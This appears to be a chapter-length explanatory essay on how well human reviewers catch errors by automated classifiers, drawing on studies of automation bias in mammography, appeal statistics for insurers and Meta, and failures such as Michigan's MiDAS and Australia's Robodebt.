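British screening rules require a trained person to evaluate every mammogram, but this protects patients only if that person catches the software's mistakes. The earlier calculations assumed that each reviewer had a single accuracy, such as 90%, regardless of the classifier's output. In practice, reviewers usually see the output, and they are much more accurate when it is right than when it is wrong.

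Two figures describe this better than one. Let *q* be the share of cases the classifier gets right, *s* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and *d* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Then

accuracy after review = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its mistakes but also overrules 4% of its correct outputs. Review then lowers accuracy to 93.7%. A more accurate classifier leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly overrule.

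### Following a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To build trust, the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

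| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 scans, or 70%. By the formula above, the three groups were right on about 62%, 64% and 71% of the scans. Even the most experienced radiologists did barely better than someone who accepted every suggestion. If the suggestions had been right 90% of the time and the radiologists had responded the same way, the most experienced would have been right on only 79%.

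These figures probably overstate the danger to patients. They compare readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so part of the gap may exist because the right suggestions helped. A wrong rating also doesn't always change a patient's care, since the ratings for a normal scan and for a harmless finding both lead back to routine screening.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software. On 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

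On 14 normal scans where the software raised a false alarm, the same readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software scores each suspicious area out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading unaided. Only two did when the software showed scores of 35 and 10.

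The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 scans because the researchers chose difficult cases, so the experiment can't show whether it helps or harms overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read scans from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were better at distinguishing the women with cancer from those without it when they used AI.

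Both results can be true. Suppose software flags 90 of 100 cancers. Taib's figures imply that readers would find about seven of the ten it misses if they worked unaided, but only four if they used the software. If the software also helps them find four more of the 90 it flags, they still find more cancers overall. This may be how radiologists in the MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support, even if some of them relied on it too much.

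Experience seems to protect people from false alarms better than from misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and seven of 30 with it, while very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. An expert can examine a false alarm and dismiss it, but has nothing flagged to examine when the software misses something.

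Reviewers sometimes agree with a wrong output because they find the same cases hard as the software does, not because of automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations, or 57%. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but hidden from the doctors, they still gave the matching diagnosis in 19 of 47, or 40%. The difference could be due to chance. Counting only agreement would have overstated the software's influence, because the doctors would have made many of the same mistakes without it.

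### Too many alarms and too few targets

Reviewers can also stop paying attention to a system that raises too many alarms, a problem called alert fatigue. Hospital software, for example, warns doctors when they prescribe drugs that may interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, since the doctor may already know about the risk and be managing it. But overriding can become a habit, and the doctor may then dismiss a serious warning too. Something similar may explain why testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands after approving dozens of requests.

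People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's ordinary work over nine months, so that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 scans in a single set, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. A laboratory test with equal numbers of targets and harmless cases can therefore overestimate how many targets a reviewer will catch at work.

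Filtering out harmless cases may help, but the effect depends on how much it raises the share of real cases. Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that if 0.4% of women screened have cancer, removing half of the scans raises the share only to 0.8%. The bank's classifier raises it much more, from 1% to 32%. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a list with a higher share of cancers may also change how readily radiologists call a scan abnormal.

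These effects make it risky to lower a threshold just to be safe. When the bank's first team lowered its threshold, it passed on 980 frauds instead of 950, but also so many more honest payments that precision fell from 32% to 17%. If reviewers recognised 95% of the frauds in the original queue, they found about 902. If they recognise only 90% in the new queue, because it is longer and fraud is a smaller share of it, they find 882, so the lower threshold has nearly doubled their work and let more fraud through.

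### Do people and AI do better together?

Some reviewers rely too little on software. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested how doctors use AI when they look for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. In 16% of cases, the examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and gave the wrong diagnosis. The published breakdown of decisions implies that the AI was right about 85% of the time and the examiners using it about 74%.

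*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people chose between fixed options, as reviewers of classifier outputs usually do, the difference from the better of the two was *g* = −0.27.

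The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers had tried the same design on several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
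| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. If they are right, human review is a weaker safeguard on tasks that software does better than people, which are the tasks organisations have most reason to automate.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI alone. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, which fits the argument for sending reviewers only the cases they handle better than the AI. *AutoAnalysis* cautions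 that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

Both meta-analyses set a demanding standard, because an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better. Chance also tends to inflate the higher of two measured averages, so the true loss may be somewhat smaller. Average performance is a poor guide to performance on unusual faults, where a reviewer might matter most.

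### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

A fault of this kind affected a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used government records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. The fault made the tool read some records as zero, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated scores.

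The staff's decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported their judgement. More than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

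Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool displayed as highest-risk, and 57% of those it displayed that way by mistake. They were more sceptical of the mistaken labels, but still followed most of them.

The screeners had several advantages over the radiologists in Taib's experiment. They knew the details of the phone call, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the original records, including the entries the tool had misread. A radiologist reading a mammogram usually has much the same image as the software. The screeners had also learned the job before they had the tool, so they knew how to decide without a score. Staff who start with the tool might not do as well.

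The fault was not a planned experiment, so the study can't determine which of these advantages mattered most. Many of the displayed scores were only slightly wrong. Some recalculated scores may also have used information that the county updated after the call, such as who was suspected of harming the child, which would make them an imperfect standard for the correct score.

The tool displayed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the data behind each score might have helped staff find the fault itself, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records. Correcting individual cases helps, but someone still has to notice the pattern and repair the tool.

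### Review in name only

Allegheny's screeners could look things up before they decided, but doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, reportedly decided far too quickly to do so. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by the news organisation ProPublica, describes the process. Software looked for claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

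Those reviews add up to about 100 hours. At five minutes a claim, they would have taken 25,000. Cigna replied that the process helped it pay doctors faster and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay the bill if Cigna refuses the claim.

Software that needs a doctor's approval is at level 5 on the ten-point scale of automation. But nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the software was effectively deciding most of these claims. A quick review can be reasonable if the rule is so simple that the doctor has nothing to judge, but then the signature adds no protection, and the company should test the rule as it would any automatic action. A requirement for a clinician to review denials, such as the one for some Medicare plans, has the same weakness if it doesn't specify what a review involves.

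Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial systems. An agency can adopt a system it has good reason to distrust, promise that a person will check the results, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the system.

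Allegheny County is a partial counterexample because its staff caught many errors. Researchers learned this only because the tool malfunctioned, which supports Green's demand for evidence beforehand. But his proposal is harder to meet than a rule requiring human involvement, and it could delay a system that would do better than unaided staff. That delay is easier to justify when the system decides who loses benefits than when it sorts a queue.

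### Conditions that make review useful

To review flagged cases well, people first need time and evidence the classifier didn't have. A reviewer who sees only what the classifier saw may repeat its mistakes, however long the review takes. A bank reviewer, for example, could learn more by phoning the customer than by spending another five minutes on the same payment.

Reviewers can also form a view before they see the classifier's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. Radiologists in the MASAI trial first read each scan without the software's marks, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The trial's good results fit Pesapane's advice, but the trial did not separately test the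 effect of reading the scan first.

Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* also made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted its recommendation 79% of the time and were right in 96% of those cases. When they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. The Barrett's oesophagus examiners also decided first, yet they often ignored good advice. Writing down an answer first may keep people from following the software too easily, but it could also make them reluctant to change their minds.

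Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the output. In Allegheny, supervisors had to approve leaving a top-risk case uninvestigated, yet staff still left about a third of these cases uninvestigated. An organisation can require approval for only one of the two decisions, as Allegheny did, if it considers one error much worse than the other. Staff would find it harder to overrule the software if their manager treated every disagreement as a mistake or lost time.

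Finally, the organisation can measure how often reviewers and the classifier disagree. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write a line every time they overrule the software or it overrules them, so that after a year they can see where the software fails in their department. At the bank, a perfect reviewer would confirm 950 of the 2,930 marked payments, or 32%. If reviewers confirm 90%, or 2,637, they must be wrongly confirming at least 1,687 honest payments. A high confirmation rate is a warning sign only because precision is low; if 95% of the marks were right, the bank would learn very little from a 95% confirmation rate.

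The bank can measure *d* directly by giving reviewers some cases with deliberately wrong outputs and ensuring that no decision on them takes effect. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed manipulated advice in about a third of cases. With 100 test cases, the bank could estimate *d*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, to within about ten percentage points. Waiting for 100 natural errors would take much longer if the classifier is usually right.

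Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns that experienced readers who are used to good AI software may not notice when an update makes it worse (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of scans that represents its own patients.

### Tumbler Ridge

Reviewers can consider a case seriously and still make a decision that later looks disastrous. In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and some urged managers to do so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Police allege that in February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people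 and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).

The classifier had flagged the case, and nothing suggests that the reviewers just followed its output. The outcome depended on their threshold for referring a case to police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its policy then required before it would contact police. A threat can be serious long before anyone can show that it is imminent, so this standard was bound to leave some dangerous people unreported.

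Banning the account had limited effect because the user had a second one. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but the company discovered the second account only after the authorities released her name.

It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since that depends on what the police could have found and done. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

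OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the attack. Reviewers can now refer someone who has not discussed a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that staff assess flagged conversations in context and send the more serious ones for deeper investigation.

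A lower threshold for referral means that more harmless people are referred, which is easy to overlook after a massacre. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 flagged accounts, and five belong to people who will attack someone. With strict criteria, they refer two of the five and 20 harmless people. With looser criteria, they refer four of the five and 200 harmless people, or 90 more false referrals for each additional attacker identified. If a referral leads to a discreet check by the police, many people would think this well worth it. It is much harder to accept if officers arrive with guns drawn or a court takes away someone's children.

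*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and says that investigators received only his messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, they had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, which made their investigation a poor check on the referral.

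Referrals also expose private conversations, and could discourage people with violent thoughts from discussing them or asking for help. OpenAI is adding a milder response that doesn't involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) explains that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A wrong pause does far less harm than a wrong arrest, so software can reasonably pause an account on weaker evidence, though a pause won't stop a determined attacker.

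OpenAI made more than 200 referrals over possible violence between July and September 2026. As Rijo points out, the company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. If reviewers wrongly decide against a referral, OpenAI may learn of the mistake only after an attack, so its outcomes are also selectively labelled. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027. To help outsiders judge the new threshold, the report would need to include how many accounts the reviewers considered, how many they referred and what the police found.

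## Automatic penalties and the limits of appeal

OpenAI's reviewers look at a flagged account before anyone contacts the police. Many organisations instead let software impose a penalty immediately, and a human reviews the case afterwards only if the person affected appeals.

### Review on request

Suppose the bank automatically freezes the 2,930 accounts its classifier flags, 1,980 of which belong to honest customers. If 60% of those customers appeal and 90% of their appeals succeed, the bank unfreezes 1,069 accounts and 911 honest customers stay locked out. If reviewers with the same 90% accuracy had read every case first, they would have wrongly frozen only 198.

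Appeals correct a share *uv* of the wrongful penalties, where *u* is the share of wrongly penalised people who appeal and *v* is the share of their appeals that succeed. Even if every honest customer appealed, all 1,980 would lose the use of their money while they waited.

Appeals do take less work than reviewing every case. If a fifth of the 950 fraudsters also appeal, the bank's staff read 1,378 cases instead of 2,930. Appeals can also bring in new evidence, such as a receipt, so a reviewer may decide an appeal more accurately than the original case. An appeal may be enough review for a short hold on a payment, which the customer can lift by answering a text message.

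Appeals correct errors less well when appealing is hard. The customer has to notice the penalty, understand the reason for it, find evidence and persist if the bank first says no. Some people can do this much more easily than others. Suppose the bank wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts belonging to office workers and 1,000 belonging to people who speak little English, and that 80% of the first group appeal but only 20% of the second. If 90% of appeals in each group succeed, the bank restores 720 of the office workers' accounts and 180 of the others. Judging by the bank's records, the classifier would then appear to make four times as many mistakes about office workers, and a team that used those records to improve it would work on the wrong problem.

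### Denials that patients appeal

American health insurance shows how little a count of successful appeals can establish. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover older and disabled people in place of the government's own Medicare programme. They often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer has to approve a treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, gives the shares behind these figures for 2024:

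| | Requests | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 100% |
| Never appealed | About 3.63 million | 88.5% |
| Appealed, denial upheld | About 91,000 | 2.2% |
| Appealed, denial overturned in full or in part | About 381,000 | 9.3% |

The figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part. Insurers overturned 80.7% of the denials that people appealed, but the share of all denials that were wrong may be much lower, because patients and doctors probably appeal when they have a strong case. If every denial that nobody appealed was correct, at most 381,000 denials in the year were wrongful, or about one in 11. If about 80% of all denials were wrong, the total would be more than 3.3 million. The overturn rate is consistent with both totals and anything in between.

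An overturned denial may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. Even then, the patient waited for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

The trend in appeals suggests that many unappealed denials could have been overturned. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet the overturn rate stayed above 80% every year. If people had already been appealing all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weak, and the overturn rate should have dropped sharply. This is only weak evidence, because the insurers' rules and the mix of treatments also changed.

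Overturn rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. Centene overturned 95.5% of the denials that its members appealed, and Kaiser overturned 51.0%. Centene may make worse initial decisions, or it may be more willing to correct them. An insurer could lower its overturn rate simply by rejecting more appeals. Appeal rates differ even more, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health.

An insurer could settle the question by having independent doctors read a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. A sample of 1,000 would give the share of wrongful denials to within about three percentage points. The bank had to check 14,000 closed payments because it was measuring something very rare.

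### One removal in ten, one post in a thousand

Social media companies make far more decisions than insurers do. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in three months. Meta removed less than 1% of them, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. It also reported its precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

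About one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 posts was wrongly removed. Both figures count the same mistakes, the first as a share of removals and the second as a share of all posts. If Meta removed 8,000 posts out of a million and 800 of them should have stayed up, the mistakes would be 10% of removals and 0.08% of posts.

The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone about to post. At a rate of one mistaken removal per 1,000 posts, a single holiday photograph would almost certainly stay up, but a shop that posts 20 times a week would lose about one post a year, and more if its products look like something Meta forbids.

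Once Meta has removed a post, the larger figure applies, because both the person who wrote the post and a manager deciding how many people should handle appeals want to know how often removals are wrong. If one removal in ten is wrong, rejecting appeals by default is hard to justify.

Neither figure includes harmful posts that Meta failed to remove. Both also depend on judgements about which removals were correct, and those judgements can change. Meta reported in the same document that the measured prevalence of nudity had risen on both platforms, largely because it had changed how it trained the reviewers who label the samples.

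Like Microsoft's spam filters, Meta's systems can produce a sudden burst of mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a steady error rate in the last quarter of 2025, except during what the company calls a very brief period, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

### When the penalty is a ban

Meta's precision figures cover posts, and losing an account is much worse than losing a post. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, describes two ways Meta can ban an account in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). Meta can ban an account that reaches a limit of strikes for repeated violations, or ban it after a single violation that it considers extreme.

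One mistake is enough to trigger a ban for a single violation, so requiring several strikes gives some protection against random errors. Suppose Meta bans accounts after five strikes, and one strike in ten is wrong. If the mistakes are independent, only one banned account in 100,000 has five wrong strikes, but about 41% have at least one and would not have reached the limit without it. Mistakes may not be independent, since someone who often posts the same kind of harmless picture could collect several strikes for it.

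In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised that people would keep a key role in the most important decisions, including appeals against bans. But *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that the plan also gave AI more power over appeals, and that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta intended to send more requests for human review to language models by the end of the year. Both accounts are technically consistent with Meta's promise, because people can have a key role in appeals while reading only a few of them.

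Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in March for alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule the profile had broken, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

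Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times had asked about.

His objection to the five cases is fair. Journalists look for people who say Meta has wronged them, so such cases can't show how often any tool makes mistakes. Meta is the only party in the dispute with enough data to measure that. But whichever tool banned Hanson, a good appeal process should have given her a reason and a chance to answer it. Mistakes also continued into the autumn, affecting candidates for whom an appeal that succeeds after election day is of little use. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Brazilian president Lula's campaign, an American protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions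 that Meta blamed on errors in its systems.

The 13% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. If it means 13% fewer mistakes per decision, the total number of mistakes would rise if the new tools made over 15% more decisions. The figure also doesn't separate minor mistakes, such as deleting a comment, from serious ones, such as deleting a business's account.

For account bans, the number of uncorrected mistakes matters more than the total number of mistakes. Suppose staff wrongly ban 1,000 accounts and appeals restore half of them, so 500 people lose their accounts for good. An AI system that makes 13% fewer mistakes wrongly bans 870. If automated appeals restore only 30% of those, 609 people lose their accounts for good, so the more accurate system does more lasting harm. It would do less only if appeals restored at least 43%. These numbers are invented, but Meta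 could publish the real ones. The Oversight Board has asked platforms to report how many accounts they disable and under which rules. It would also help to know how many appeals succeed.

### Making an appeal worth having

The board received more than 750 public comments on its case, many from people who had lost accounts. Some described appeals that Meta rejected within moments. The board argues that an appeal is not effective if the company just reruns the same automated process. Software given the same inputs will probably make the same mistake. The board wants users to be able to give written reasons and human review to have priority in borderline cases.

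Human review does not always prevent wrongful penalties either. In a 2025 BBC report quoted by Slashdot, a human moderator apparently checked and confirmed a man's Instagram ban. The following month Instagram restored the account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. A reviewer who sees only the flagged post and the software's verdict has little chance of noticing that hackers controlled the account.

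Athenia Rodney runs a group that celebrates Juneteenth, the American holiday marking the end of slavery. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Constantin writes that nothing worked until The New York Times intervened.

The case before the board involved the opposite error, but the victim had the same difficulty reaching anyone. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not act on these threats until she complained to employees she knew. The board agreed with the decision to ban the account but criticised the delay. People with contacts had a better chance of getting either kind of mistake corrected, whether a wrongful ban or a threat left online.

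The journalist's case also shows why Meta can't always wait for a reviewer before it acts, but Meta can stop a threat without deleting the account. The board notes that Meta's penalties for Instagram users jump from losing the ability to broadcast live to losing the account permanently. It suggests steps in between, such as a temporary suspension or a period when the user can read but not post. As with the bank's holds, software could then act within seconds and leave permanent removal to a person.

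### Michigan's fraud findings

Nobody outside Meta knows how many wrongly banned users never appealed. Michigan has an unusually complete version of the same count for another kind of penalty, because the state later checked the cases that nobody had appealed.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS could issue fraud findings and penalties without staff review. The state garnished some people's wages and later dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

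A widely quoted comparison gives an error rate of 93% for wholly automated findings and 44% for those with some human involvement. The 93% came from a first batch of 22,427 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. In May 2017 the Associated Press gave the figure of 44% for the cases with staff involvement, when the agency was only halfway through them and put the reversal rate at 47.5%. The final figures are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

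| Who made the unappealed finding | Findings | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

People had resolved only 4,955 other cases through appeals. Even if every appeal succeeded, they corrected at most about a tenth of the wrongful findings.

In February 2016, the state's auditor found that judges had affirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The unappealed findings turned out to be nearly as bad, so the appeals had been an accurate warning. This shows that a low appeal rate is no evidence that people accept a decision as correct, though it doesn't prove that Medicare Advantage denials are equally bad.

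Many of the accused may not have known that they could appeal, or even that the state had accused them. A lawsuit alleged that the system sent questions to online accounts where people never saw them, then treated their silence as grounds for a finding (the Associated Press). The auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people missed the deadline. Those who did appeal faced a backlog of cases waiting for a judge, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

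In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. The system could detect a mismatch in the records, but a mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty. The agency also reversed findings for lack of proof when an employer could not or would not supply a weekly breakdown of wages, so it may have cleared a few people who had cheated.

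The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, but the state didn't choose at random which cases went to an investigator, so differences between the cases may explain part of it. Even 44% is terrible, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) helps explain why it was so high. In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would seem to have earned about $460 every week, including weeks when they claimed benefits. Investigators who followed the agency's practice had no reason to question the averaging. Excluding reversals due to averaging, the rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%.

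Some findings were also based on incomplete data, which no investigator could have seen from the file. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a data import problem that often led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used averages similarly, but on a far larger scale. Its debt-collection scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, ran between 2015 and 2019 and compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The scheme applied a fixed arithmetical rule and, unlike a classifier, had no score or threshold that could be adjusted to make it safer.

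Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. The system spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates a debt as if she had hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings all year, but people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year seldom have steady earnings.

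Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records. Under the scheme, the agency wrote to the person instead. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system used the average. In effect, people had to appeal against debts that nobody had checked. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

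Some people did appeal, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that heard their cases ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. According to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023, the government did not challenge the rulings at a higher level, where the decisions would have been public. It cancelled or recalculated the debts of the people who had won, but kept averaging other people's incomes until November 2019.

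An agency that loses an appeal can check whether the same rule decided other cases and correct those without waiting for more complaints. Michigan eventually did so, but late refunds can be hard to deliver. In 2019, more than three years after it stopped issuing fraud findings by computer, the state was still trying to find about 500 people it owed refunds, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

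## When the law requires a person to decide

Michigan and Australia took years to undo penalties that faulty automated rules had produced. Some laws try to prevent such mistakes by requiring a person to make certain decisions, or at least to take part in them. To apply such a law, a court has to determine whether the software made the decision or only informed it, and companies have an incentive to say that their software only informed it.

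### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the result, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

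SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain its data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details and weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

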